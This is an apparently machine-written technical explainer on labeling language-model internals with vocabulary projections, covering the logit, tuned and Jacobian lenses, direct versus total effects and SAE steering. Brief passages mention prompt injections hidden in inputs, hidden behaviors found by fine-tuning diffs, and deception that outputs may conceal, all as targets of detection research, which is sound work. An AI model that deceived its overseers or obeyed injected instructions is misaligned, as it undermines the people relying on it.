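# Labeling a model's internal components with its own output vocabulary

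## What it means to label a component with the model's own words

Vocabulary-based labeling is a family of methods for naming the internal parts of a neural network with words the network already handles. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, that have no descriptions attached. Its last step turns one of these vectors into a score for every word the model can produce. A researcher can apply that step to vectors from elsewhere in the model and see which words score highest. A similar method works for models that match pictures to text, such as CLIP, because they place images and sentences in the same embedding space. A researcher can then describe an internal vector by the sentences closest to it.

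The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that such study becomes necessary when the question concerns something that outputs may hide, such as deception. Producing a list of words takes little compute, often just one matrix multiplication. Working out what can be concluded from the list is harder and depends on how the model builds up its answer.

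### From tokens to scores

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A model then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. The attention part has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from earlier token positions (or the current one) into the current position. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes a single number from the incoming vector and contributes its own fixed vector, scaled by that number.

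Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. They also show that each head in a layer makes its own addition to the stream. The usual formula stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, but the answer is the same if the matrix is cut into one block per head, each head's result is multiplied by its block, and the products are added. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream at the first layer holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one.

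Two operations turn the final vector into that prediction. Normalization divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then gives every token a score, called a logit. The score is the dot product of the token's row with the vector: multiply matching coordinates and add the results. Written out for a model with L layers,

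logits = W · (x + a₁ + m₁ + … + a_L + m_L) / σ

where x is the starting token vector, each a is the output of an attention layer, each m is the output of an MLP, σ is the normalization factor and W is the unembedding matrix (with a fixed rescaling of each coordinate folded in). A last function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

Vocabulary projection means multiplying an internal vector by W, with or without correcting the vector first. The best-known case is the logit lens, which projects the whole residual stream at a middle layer with no correction. The resulting ranked list of tokens is called the readout. A label is the name someone then gives to the component. A component can be any internal part one might want to name: a hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and position), a neuron, a head, a weight vector or a learned direction.

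### A model with two dimensions

Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a web page for exploring model internals, uses a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A person thinks of a spider and then of eight. The model Qwen answers correctly without writing any step in between.

A far smaller model facing the same question might have a vocabulary of three tokens and vectors of two numbers. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". The final hidden state is (0.2, 1.0). With the normalization factor set to 1 for simplicity, "spider" scores 0.2, "eight" scores 1.0 and "the" scores −0.2 − 1.0 = −1.2. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 29, 64 and 7 percent, so the hidden state is labeled "eight", the most probable token.

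Suppose the hidden state is the sum of two terms, one from an attention head and one from a later MLP. We can take the same dot products with each term.

| Vector | Coordinates | spider | eight | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| MLP | (−0.6, 0.9) | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Hidden state (sum) | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.2 |

Every score in the bottom row is the sum of the two scores above it, which is why a researcher can project a single term. The head's result is an exact share of the final score, even though the model never multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix separately. Read this way, the head gets the label "spider" and the MLP gets the label "eight".

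Normalization divides the sum by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the shares add up only if the researcher divides every term by the factor from the model's actual run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits are linear in the layer outputs when this factor is held fixed. In the toy model, the factor would be 0.72 (the root mean square of 0.2 and 1.0), and the head's share of the "spider" score would be 1.11. Normalizing the head's output by its own size instead would inflate the share to 1.40.

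### Direct effect and total effect

The share in the table is the head's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the scores without passing through any later layer. But later layers also read the residual stream. Suppose the MLP in the example responds only to the "spider" direction and otherwise adds nothing. Removing the head then also removes the MLP's contribution, so the score of "eight" drops from 1.0 to 0, although the head's direct effect on "eight" was only 0.1. For "spider", the head's direct effect is 0.8, but its total effect, which includes later layers, is only 0.2, because the MLP subtracts 0.6 in response to the head. The label "spider" is therefore a fair description of what the head adds to the stream but a poor description of how it affects the answer.

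Real models show both discrepancies. McGrath and colleagues compared total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for Honus Wagner's sport. They measured total effect by ablation, here replacing a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, even though it also deprives later layers of their input. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

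In an appendix to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) list what a direct projection leaves out. It omits the final rescaling, which does not change the ranking of heads within one prediction; later attention heads, which may amplify or cancel what an earlier head added; and later MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs is the most serious omission, because they transform their input nonlinearly and no fixed matrix can replace them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics problems, gives a clear example. Some late heads in a Gemma model have zero direct effect on the sign the model writes, yet ablating them on one class of problems changes how strongly the model favors that sign, because the heads act through later MLPs.

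The opposite bias favors components near the output. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines, the later half of the layers receives about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components had a similar effect in both halves, changing 32 percent of predictions for the later half and 29 percent for the earlier half.

Researchers disagree about how much this damages a label. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues that projecting a component which works mainly through later parts captures a side effect and yields an "illusory" interpretation. It recommends following the component's actual route, so an MLP output that reaches the prediction through a later head is multiplied by that head's matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. Results from Gema and colleagues support a milder view.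 In a task of finding a fact in a long text, they ranked heads by direct effect on the correct answer, and then by the effect of intervening on one head at a time. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads in one model and three in another. Yet ablating the 50 heads with the highest direct scores took one model's performance from 0.401 to 0.000, while ablating random heads did little. The heads with high direct effect mattered as a group, but direct effect was not a reliable guide to the importance of any single head, and a label usually describes a single component.

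### Three claims a label can make

Labeling a component "spider" may mean that the component raises the model's score for that word (an output claim), that it carries the concept of a spider (a content claim), or that the model uses it for a purpose, such as finding how many legs a spider has (a role claim). These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a component when another is false.

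A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active directions out of many thousands. Each direction is an SAE feature. To steer with a feature, a researcher adds some amount of its direction to the hidden state while the model runs and observes how the text changes. The added vector is called a steering vector. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) projected features of Gemma 2 models onto the vocabulary and then steered with them. For one feature at layer 22, the top tokens in the projection were "hair" and its variants. When steered with this feature at moderate strength, the model continued a neutral sentence by writing about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. This result supports an output claim because steering tests the feature's total effect on the output, while the projection shows only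 the direct part.

The top readout tokens of one layer 8 feature included several spellings of "primary". Of the tokens that activated the feature most strongly, 82 percent were also among its top readout tokens, so the content claim looks sound, at least for the word itself. To say that the feature carries the concept, we would also want it to activate on texts that express the idea in other words, and not to activate when the idea is absent. But when the researchers steered with this feature after a neutral prompt, the probability of its readout tokens hardly rose. At high strength the model mostly repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if it were continuing a text that had just said "primary". The output claim that a reader would naturally take from the readout therefore fails this test. In samples of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, Arad and colleagues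 rarely found a feature that scored high on both tests. Readouts tended to match the features' input in early layers and the words they promoted in late layers, while many in the middle layers matched neither.

A claim about a component's role needs evidence that connects the component to a task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines a transformer that fills number grids under rules about rows, columns and boxes. One head attends to the digits already placed in the middle three columns, and the projection of its output lowers the scores of digits that a column already contains. The proposed role is to enforce the column rule. Replacing the head's output with its average shifted the target digits' logits by 1.43, compared with −0.17 for a control set. The attention pattern, readout and ablation all support this role, and the control shows that the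 effect is specific. Without the ablation, the role would have been only a good guess based on the readout. This role is also much easier to check than one such as "plans a deception", because the task has exact rules.

### Probes and labels from inputs

Vocabulary projection has two older alternatives. One is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from hidden states. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, point out that this takes a separate probe for each layer and a set of categories fixed beforehand, whereas projection needs neither because it uses the model's own output step. However, projection can return only what the vocabulary has a token for. A probe can be trained to detect any property for which someone has labeled examples, but it may succeed by picking up a correlated property. Barez and colleagues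 treat a successful probe as evidence that information is present, and the tokens from an uncorrected projection as at most information one can recover from the state. Neither result establishes causation, because later layers may not use the information.

The other competing method collects the inputs that activate a component most strongly and asks a person or a language model what they have in common. Such a label is a claim about content from the start, and it can miss the component's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that responds to text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the inputs and the promoted words suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen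 (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found features that were labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on their strongest inputs. Steering with these features produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also ran the comparison on thousands of features from four models. Labels from activating inputs were generally better for predicting which new texts would activate a feature, while labels from vocabulary projection were better for identifying the text a model wrote when the researchers amplified the feature. The margins were often large, up to 15 to 30 percent. With few exceptions, combining the sources beat any single one on both tests. A vocabulary label is therefore the better starting point for an output claim, while a content claim should also draw on the inputs.

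### The order of work

The researcher first chooses a readout that suits the component, because a method that works on the last layers may return noise in the first ones, and a head or a neuron needs different treatment from a whole hidden state. The resulting label should stay attached to the full ranked list of tokens, since a single name hides how mixed the list was. Before running experiments, the researcher checks that the method did not supply the label itself, for instance by running the same procedure on a random vector and seeing whether it also yields a plausible name. The researcher then ablates the component or steers with it, and compares the change with what the label predicts and with what a control produces. After these steps, the researcher can use the label in an audit, stating which of the three claims they are making.

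## Reading a hidden state through the output layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, the simplest way to read a hidden state, applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer as if that layer were the last. It needs no training, and *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) estimates that it adds about 10 percent to the compute needed to run the model. In many models the readout is informative in the upper layers and close to noise in the lower ones. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, adds a trained correction to make the lower layers readable. It predicts the model's output better, but newer evidence suggests that it often does so by skipping to the model's final answer, which makes it a poor source of labels for intermediate steps.

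### The logit lens step by step

A researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the residual stream h after layer ℓ at one token position. The final normalization, the unembedding matrix W and the softmax then turn it into a probability for every token:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

In the toy model, the residual stream holds (0.8, 0.1) between the attention head and the MLP. Dividing this vector by its root mean square, 0.57, gives (1.40, 0.18), and the softmax turns the resulting scores into 74 percent for "spider", 22 percent for "eight" and 4 percent for "the". After the MLP, "eight" has the highest probability. Reading the two states in order recovers both steps of the reasoning, "spider" and then "eight", although the model outputs only "eight".

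What the lens leaves out is easiest to see in a formula from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's actual logits are

logits = W · norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add)

and the logit lens sets the later additions to zero. It is therefore exact after the last layer. At any earlier layer it answers a hypothetical question: what would the model predict if it skipped all the remaining layers?

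nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method on GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers sometimes returned nonsense. Higher up came words that at least had the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. On a passage about GPT-3, the text "an aut" first gave "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million". The final one was a comma, although the passage went on with "billion".

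The readouts almost never showed the input token, even right after the first layer. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from input to output. One test used a text that mentions plasma and later repeats the phrase "when people say", with "plasma" as the next word again. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked low at that position until the last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the token kept a fairly high rank through the later layers. The information was already in the model, but at a different position from the one where the answer appeared, so a token's absence from one readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

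As nostalgebraist points out, a model could compute exactly the same outputs even if each layer first rotated the vector in some arbitrary way, and the lens would then return gibberish. Residual connections make this less likely because layers only add to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless training leads the model to change them. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also makes it less likely by favoring many small changes over a few big ones. But these are tendencies, and some models depart from them.

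### Normalization, bias terms and what to measure

Researchers who use the lens have to make a few choices that can change the label, including how to normalize the intermediate state. They usually apply the model's own final normalization, dividing the intermediate state by its own size. This differs from calculating a component's share of the score, which uses the final state's size. Dividing by a different size makes the probabilities flatter or more peaked, but it doesn't change the order of the tokens as long as nothing is added afterwards.

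The normalization must also happen exactly once. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, checked for every prompt that the lens at the last layer reproduced the model's real output. This test is easy to run and worth copying. Billa reports that the lens's accuracy drops at the last layer of some models, to 0.002 on geography prompts in a Qwen model, and attributes this to a normalization mismatch. But at the last layer the formula is the model's own output step, so a correct implementation has to match the model's accuracy. Some libraries return the last hidden state already normalized, and normalizing it again could cause such a drop.

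A less visible choice is whether to include the bias term. GPT-2's normalization ends by adding a learned vector β. Since W · (n + β) = W · n + W · β, the lens adds the same scores, W · β, to every readout. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that these scores largely track how common each word is. In GPT-2 small, their Spearman correlation with word frequency (the agreement between two rankings, where 1 is perfect) was 0.78. The researchers also measured how far the model's average prediction lies from the word frequencies in its training text, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Removing β raised this distance from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only to 0.17 in the two largest. In the related model BERT, hidden states hardly pointed along the direction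 of β before the model added it, so the frequency information came from the output step, not the state.

The normalization bias can have a large effect on a readout. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner's project, found that the token GPT-2 small eventually predicts had a median rank of 43 at the first layer with the bias and 910 without it. Much of the apparent early success came from the bias favoring common words. It makes sense to keep the bias when asking what the model would predict at a given layer, and to drop it when labeling what the state contains. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use a normalization without a bias term, but word frequency can still affect their readouts through the unembedding matrix. Billa attributes stray accuracies of 1 to 3 percent to this effect and treats a concept as readable only above 10 percent.

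The last choice is what to measure:

- A rank shows that a token is near the top even when its probability is tiny, which suits the middle layers. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, takes the first token of each content word in an entity's name and records the best rank among them. It leaves out the last layer, where the readout is just the output.
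- A probability shows when a token takes over, but it can stay near zero while the token climbs from rank 10,000 to rank 10.
- A difference of logits compares two candidate answers, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Belrose and colleagues used the equivalent difference of log probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. A fixed preference for the more common word does not cancel, and the difference also hides whether some third token outscored both.

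### Representational drift

The logit lens relies on a middle layer storing "spider" along the same direction as the last layer. This fails under representational drift, where the same information lies along different directions at different depths. If the toy model stored its two coordinates in swapped order until the last layer, the middle state would be (0.1, 0.8), and the lens would output "eight" when the model had only computed "spider".

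Belrose and colleagues looked for drift by comparing how the coordinates of hidden states vary together at different layers. These patterns were less similar the further apart two layers were, and the final layer's pattern often differed sharply from those before it. Part of the difference came from a few coordinates with extremely large variation. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. When these two were removed, the patterns still drifted smoothly from layer to layer.

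The logit lens's results vary a lot from model to model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a variant that keeps the model's last layer and skips only the layers in between. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2. The top token can therefore represent the next word in one model and the current word in another.

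Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens gives certain tokens higher probability whatever the text. They averaged each token's probability over a large sample, once for the lens and once for the real output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers, while the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. Some of the changes in a column of logit-lens outputs are therefore predictable without looking at the text, which undermines the habit of reading the column as a model gradually revising its prediction. A token that tops the readout on most inputs is also a poor label for the hidden state on any of them.

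### The tuned lens

The tuned lens transforms the hidden state before the output step:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

For each layer, the square matrix A_ℓ and the constant vector b_ℓ form an affine map. The logit lens treats whatever later layers add as zero, but its average may be far from zero, so b_ℓ supplies a learned constant instead. A_ℓ corrects for drift by converting the layer's directions into those of the last layer. In the swapped toy example, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates back would restore "spider".

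Nobody tells the map which concept a state holds. Training only adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize, on average over ordinary text,

KL(model's final distribution ‖ tuned lens distribution)

while the model itself, including W, stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues started every matrix at the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They argue that imitating the model's own predictions gives the map no incentive to learn more than the model has, a known risk when researchers train probes on correct answers.

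On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity than the logit lens. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a prediction leaves open.) It was also much less biased toward particular tokens, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The maps transfer well to related models. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than one trained on Vicuna, and the difference was not significant on conversation data. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to later tokens. Its method, which uses a trained prompt instead of an affine map, predicted the token after next from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B with 48 percent accuracy.

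Researchers can also apply the map to a single head's output. Gema and colleagues show that the map then accounts for the final rescaling and, on average, for later attention heads, but not for later MLPs. A head scores low with either lens if its output supports the answer only after an MLP has transformed it.

### Causal basis extraction

A trained map might use features of the hidden state that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that most affect the lens's output and then checks whether they also affect the model's output.

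The researchers erase a direction by replacing the hidden state's component along it with the average value over a dataset. The direction's influence is the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after erasing. An optimizer searches for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erase the same directions in the model's hidden state, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's real output changes.

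At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two sets of influences had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and little effect on the model. The model was slightly more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

A second test measured whether changing the hidden state affects the lens's prediction and the model's output in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the hidden state's content along them with content from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's prediction and the model's output were closer in direction at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

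These results are good evidence for a claim about output, but they do not establish whether the top token names what a layer currently represents, because both tests compare the lens with the model's final prediction. For example, a direction that encodes "Mars" could influence the answer "red" in both the model and the lens, and the readout might still show only "red".

### How researchers use the two lenses now

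Newer methods have overtaken both lenses for reading middle layers, but researchers still routinely use the logit lens, usually as a first look before an intervention. Rana used it to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often writes a word that the prompt has told it to avoid. On prompts where the word was very likely without the instruction, its probability in the readout stayed near zero through layer 21 and then rose. It peaked around layer 25 and fell to 0.22 by the end when the model obeyed, but kept rising to 0.86 when it disobeyed. Rana then tested which layers affected the output by copying hidden states from a run without the instruction into the run with it. Copying at layers 20 to 27, roughly where the readout had changed, raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in the cases where the model had obeyed. Copying in early layers had no effect.

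The logit lens can also decode other vectors. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for hidden behaviors by averaging the difference between a fine-tuned model's hidden states and those of its base model, then projecting the result onto the vocabulary. Replacing the logit lens with a Jacobian lens improved the results for some kinds of hidden behavior but not for others.

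The tuned lens now appears mostly as a comparison or a robustness check. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with it on 100 held-out prompts, in an exploratory run with a single random seed, and found no sign that the choice mattered much. *LatentLens* (2026) tried it on the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four model pairs and did worse in the other three. In one pair, it helped in early layers but fell 31 to 44 points behind in layers 24 to 31, even though its training penalized moving away from the identity map.

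Billa compares the lenses most directly on a practical task, choosing the layer at which to steer. The steering vector was the average hidden state on prompts with a target answer minus the average on other prompts. Billa tried it at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, then took the layer where each lens was most accurate and measured how close it came to the best layer for steering.

| Type of prompt | Logit lens, share of best effect | Tuned lens, share of best effect |
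|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

Billa's explanation is that the steering vector acts through the model's real output step, which the logit lens measures and the tuned lens alters. This is plausible for late layers, where steering worked best. But the test covered only five types of prompt in one model, and the failure on geography was complete.

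In the same study, the tuned lens found the correct answer 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens, and a small trained network placed before the output step found it earlier still. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," this network was 91 percent accurate at layer 5, where the logit lens scored zero. Billa concludes that the information is present in a nonlinear form. But a trained network can learn that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday" and produce it from a state that contains only "Wednesday". The tuned lens's affine map is less able to do this, but it can to some extent, so the tuned lens's earlier answers might come from the map and not from the model.

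### Skipping ahead to the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the two lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, placing layers on a scale from 0 (first) to 100 (last). One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then showed "Mars" and later "red". The paper also introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses measured effects on later output instead of a trained map. It showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". On a protein sequence, the tuned lens returned the next letter, and on a poem it returned whitespace. Intermediate concepts sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's list, below predictions of the output.

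The training objective explains why. In the toy model, the state (0.8, 0.1) means "spider", but the run ends with "eight" as the top word. A map trained to match the end of the run has to turn the "spider" state into one that reads "eight", and the better it does this, the less of "spider" remains visible. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, argues more generally that a map fitted between layers by regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the end, given what it represents now. The map therefore picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute.

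The size of the problem depends on the task. The researchers assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output, and checked how high the concept ranked at any layer. The tuned lens did worse than both other lenses, and it recovered almost nothing on the poetry and word-association prompts. For those two sets, the researchers read the state at a line break or a period, where the next token reveals little about the reasoning, so a lens biased toward the next token was bound to do badly.

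The paper also explains the tuned lens's advantage in early layers. In the first third of the model, the logit lens and the matrix part of the tuned lens assigned almost the same direction to each token, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Removing the constant b_ℓ reduced the difference between the two readouts to nearly zero, so almost all of the improvement in prediction came from a vector that is the same for every input. Such a constant can lower the training loss by raising the probability of tokens that are common everywhere, but it contains no information about the particular hidden state. The usual training recipe may contribute to this result, since it starts each matrix at the identity and penalizes moving away from it.

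These findings are consistent with the earlier perplexity results, in which the tuned lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token best at every depth and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network. The researchers consider the Jacobian lens's poor next-token prediction a point in its favor, and they are probably right when the goal is to read intermediate steps. The tuned lens is still better for measuring how early the answer becomes predictable.

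Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in the input. They fed the layer-by-layer probabilities of the possible answers to a standard outlier detector, which separated normal prompts from attacked ones perfectly or almost perfectly on 5 of 9 tasks. The same procedure with the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a simpler baseline, the distance of a middle-layer hidden state from its normal range, did about as well overall. They also counted the layers it took for Pythia 12B's top prediction to stop changing. On 8 of 11 tasks, the count from the tuned lens tracked how late in training the model had learned an example more closely than the count from the logit lens did.

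### Which lens to choose

In the last few layers, all of these lenses agree, so the logit lens is enough. It is also the natural first choice for picking a layer to steer at and for labeling intermediate concepts in the upper half of a model, where *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found it "very useful" despite its noise. For intermediate concepts in the lower half, the Jacobian lens is the better choice because it recovered them in layers where the logit lens returned fragments.

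The tuned lens suits questions about prediction, such as when a model settles on its answer, how much the later layers change it, or whether the prediction for one input develops unusually across layers. It is also better for studying predictions in models such as BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the plain readout fails. Using a tuned-lens token as a content label requires further evidence. A quick check is to rerun the readout with b_ℓ alone, leaving out the matrix. If the top tokens stay the same, the next step is to feed in an unrelated hidden state as well. A token that still appears after both changes comes from the lens rather than the original hidden state. No lens gave meaningful readouts in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, so states there are best left unlabeled.

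## Reading a hidden state by its average effect on later output: the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces the tuned lens's trained map with a measured one. Researchers measure how a small change in a hidden state alters the final states at the same and later positions, average the result over many texts, and use this average to translate hidden states into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their tests, the J-lens detected unstated intermediate concepts more often than either older lens. Evidence from other models is more limited and partly negative, and theorists disagree about why the method works.

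### From a small change to a readout

Take the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers pass the change on, and attention carries it to later positions, so the final state shifts at t and at positions t′ after it. For a small enough δ, the shift is linear:

change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

The term in parentheses is a Jacobian, a square table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the earlier one. The table differs from prompt to prompt and from position to position, and the J-lens averages over all of them:

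J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The Jacobian lens has no constant term like the tuned lens's b_ℓ, which accounted for most of what the tuned lens appeared to reveal in early layers.

Suppose a middle layer of the toy model holds the state (0.2, 1.0), which the logit lens labels "eight". Suppose also that raising the second coordinate by 1 raises the final state's first coordinate by 2, and raising the first coordinate by 1 raises the final state's second coordinate by 0.5. Then J maps (x, y) to (2y, 0.5x), and the state becomes (2.0, 0.1). "Spider" now scores 2.0, "eight" 0.1 and "the" −2.1, so the label changes to "spider". The "spider" information at this layer is in the second coordinate, but the logit lens scores "spider"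 by the first.

J_ℓ h_ℓ describes the words that this state, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to output now or later. It is not a prediction of the final state. A standard linear approximation starts from the output at some reference state and adds the effect of moving away from it. The J-lens leaves out that starting output and applies a rate measured for tiny changes to the whole vector. Because the description is an average over contexts, it may not hold for the current prompt.

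### What averaging keeps

Gurnee and colleagues explain that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word when a concept is present with the concept's role in that particular prompt. For example, ten prompts might all have hidden states that contain "spider". In each, a push along the "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of one other word by 3. The other word is different in each prompt, such as "eight" where the text asks about legs and "silk" where it describes a web. On the prompt about legs, "eight" therefore gains more than "spider". Averaged over all ten prompts, "spider" gains 1 and "eight" gains only 0.3.

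In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) used a forerunner of the J-lens that doesn't average. It computes a modified Jacobian for one prompt at a time, treating normalization factors, attention weights and activation gates as constants. Multiplying this Jacobian by the input vectors reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the Jacobian's strongest output directions decoded to words such as "most" and "one". However, each Jacobian holds only for the input it came from. The J-lens is less accurate, but it gives directions that a researcher can reuse on any prompt.

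An average of matrices need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, illustrate this on four open models, and then work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a push along v has on final states. The factor ρ_τ lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the effect points the same way at every later position and close to 0 when the effects at different positions cancel out. ρ_c measures the same agreement across contexts. A document's topic scores high on ρ_τ because it stays relevant from word to word, while a property such as word type scores low because it changes constantly. The J-lens therefore favors steady, widely used content and is likely to miss information that the model uses only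 briefly.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences driven by three hidden variables. They controlled how long each variable persisted, how fast it moved and how much its meaning depended on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every run. No one has yet run this test on a full-sized language model, where researchers can't control these properties.

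### Derivatives and regression

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives an intuitive reason why a derivative should avoid the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer. A regression also captures what usually follows from a concept, whereas a derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal increase in the concept. That increase is too small to trigger further processing, so the derivative captures only the concept itself.

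Suppose the toy model's MLP adds "eight" only when the "spider" coordinate is above 0.5. At 0.8, a tiny increase doesn't change the MLP's output, so the derivative contains "spider" but not "eight". A regression over many texts, however, would find that states with a lot of "spider" usually end as "eight".

But the argument has gaps. If the MLP's output grows in proportion to the "spider" coordinate, the derivative does include "eight". Averaging can also bring back the threshold's effect, because although most states lie far from 0.5 and contribute nothing, a tiny increase makes a very large difference for the few that lie close to it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that when hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian is exactly the slope that a least-squares regression would find when predicting the average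 of the present and later final states, so it has no advantage over a regression with the same target.

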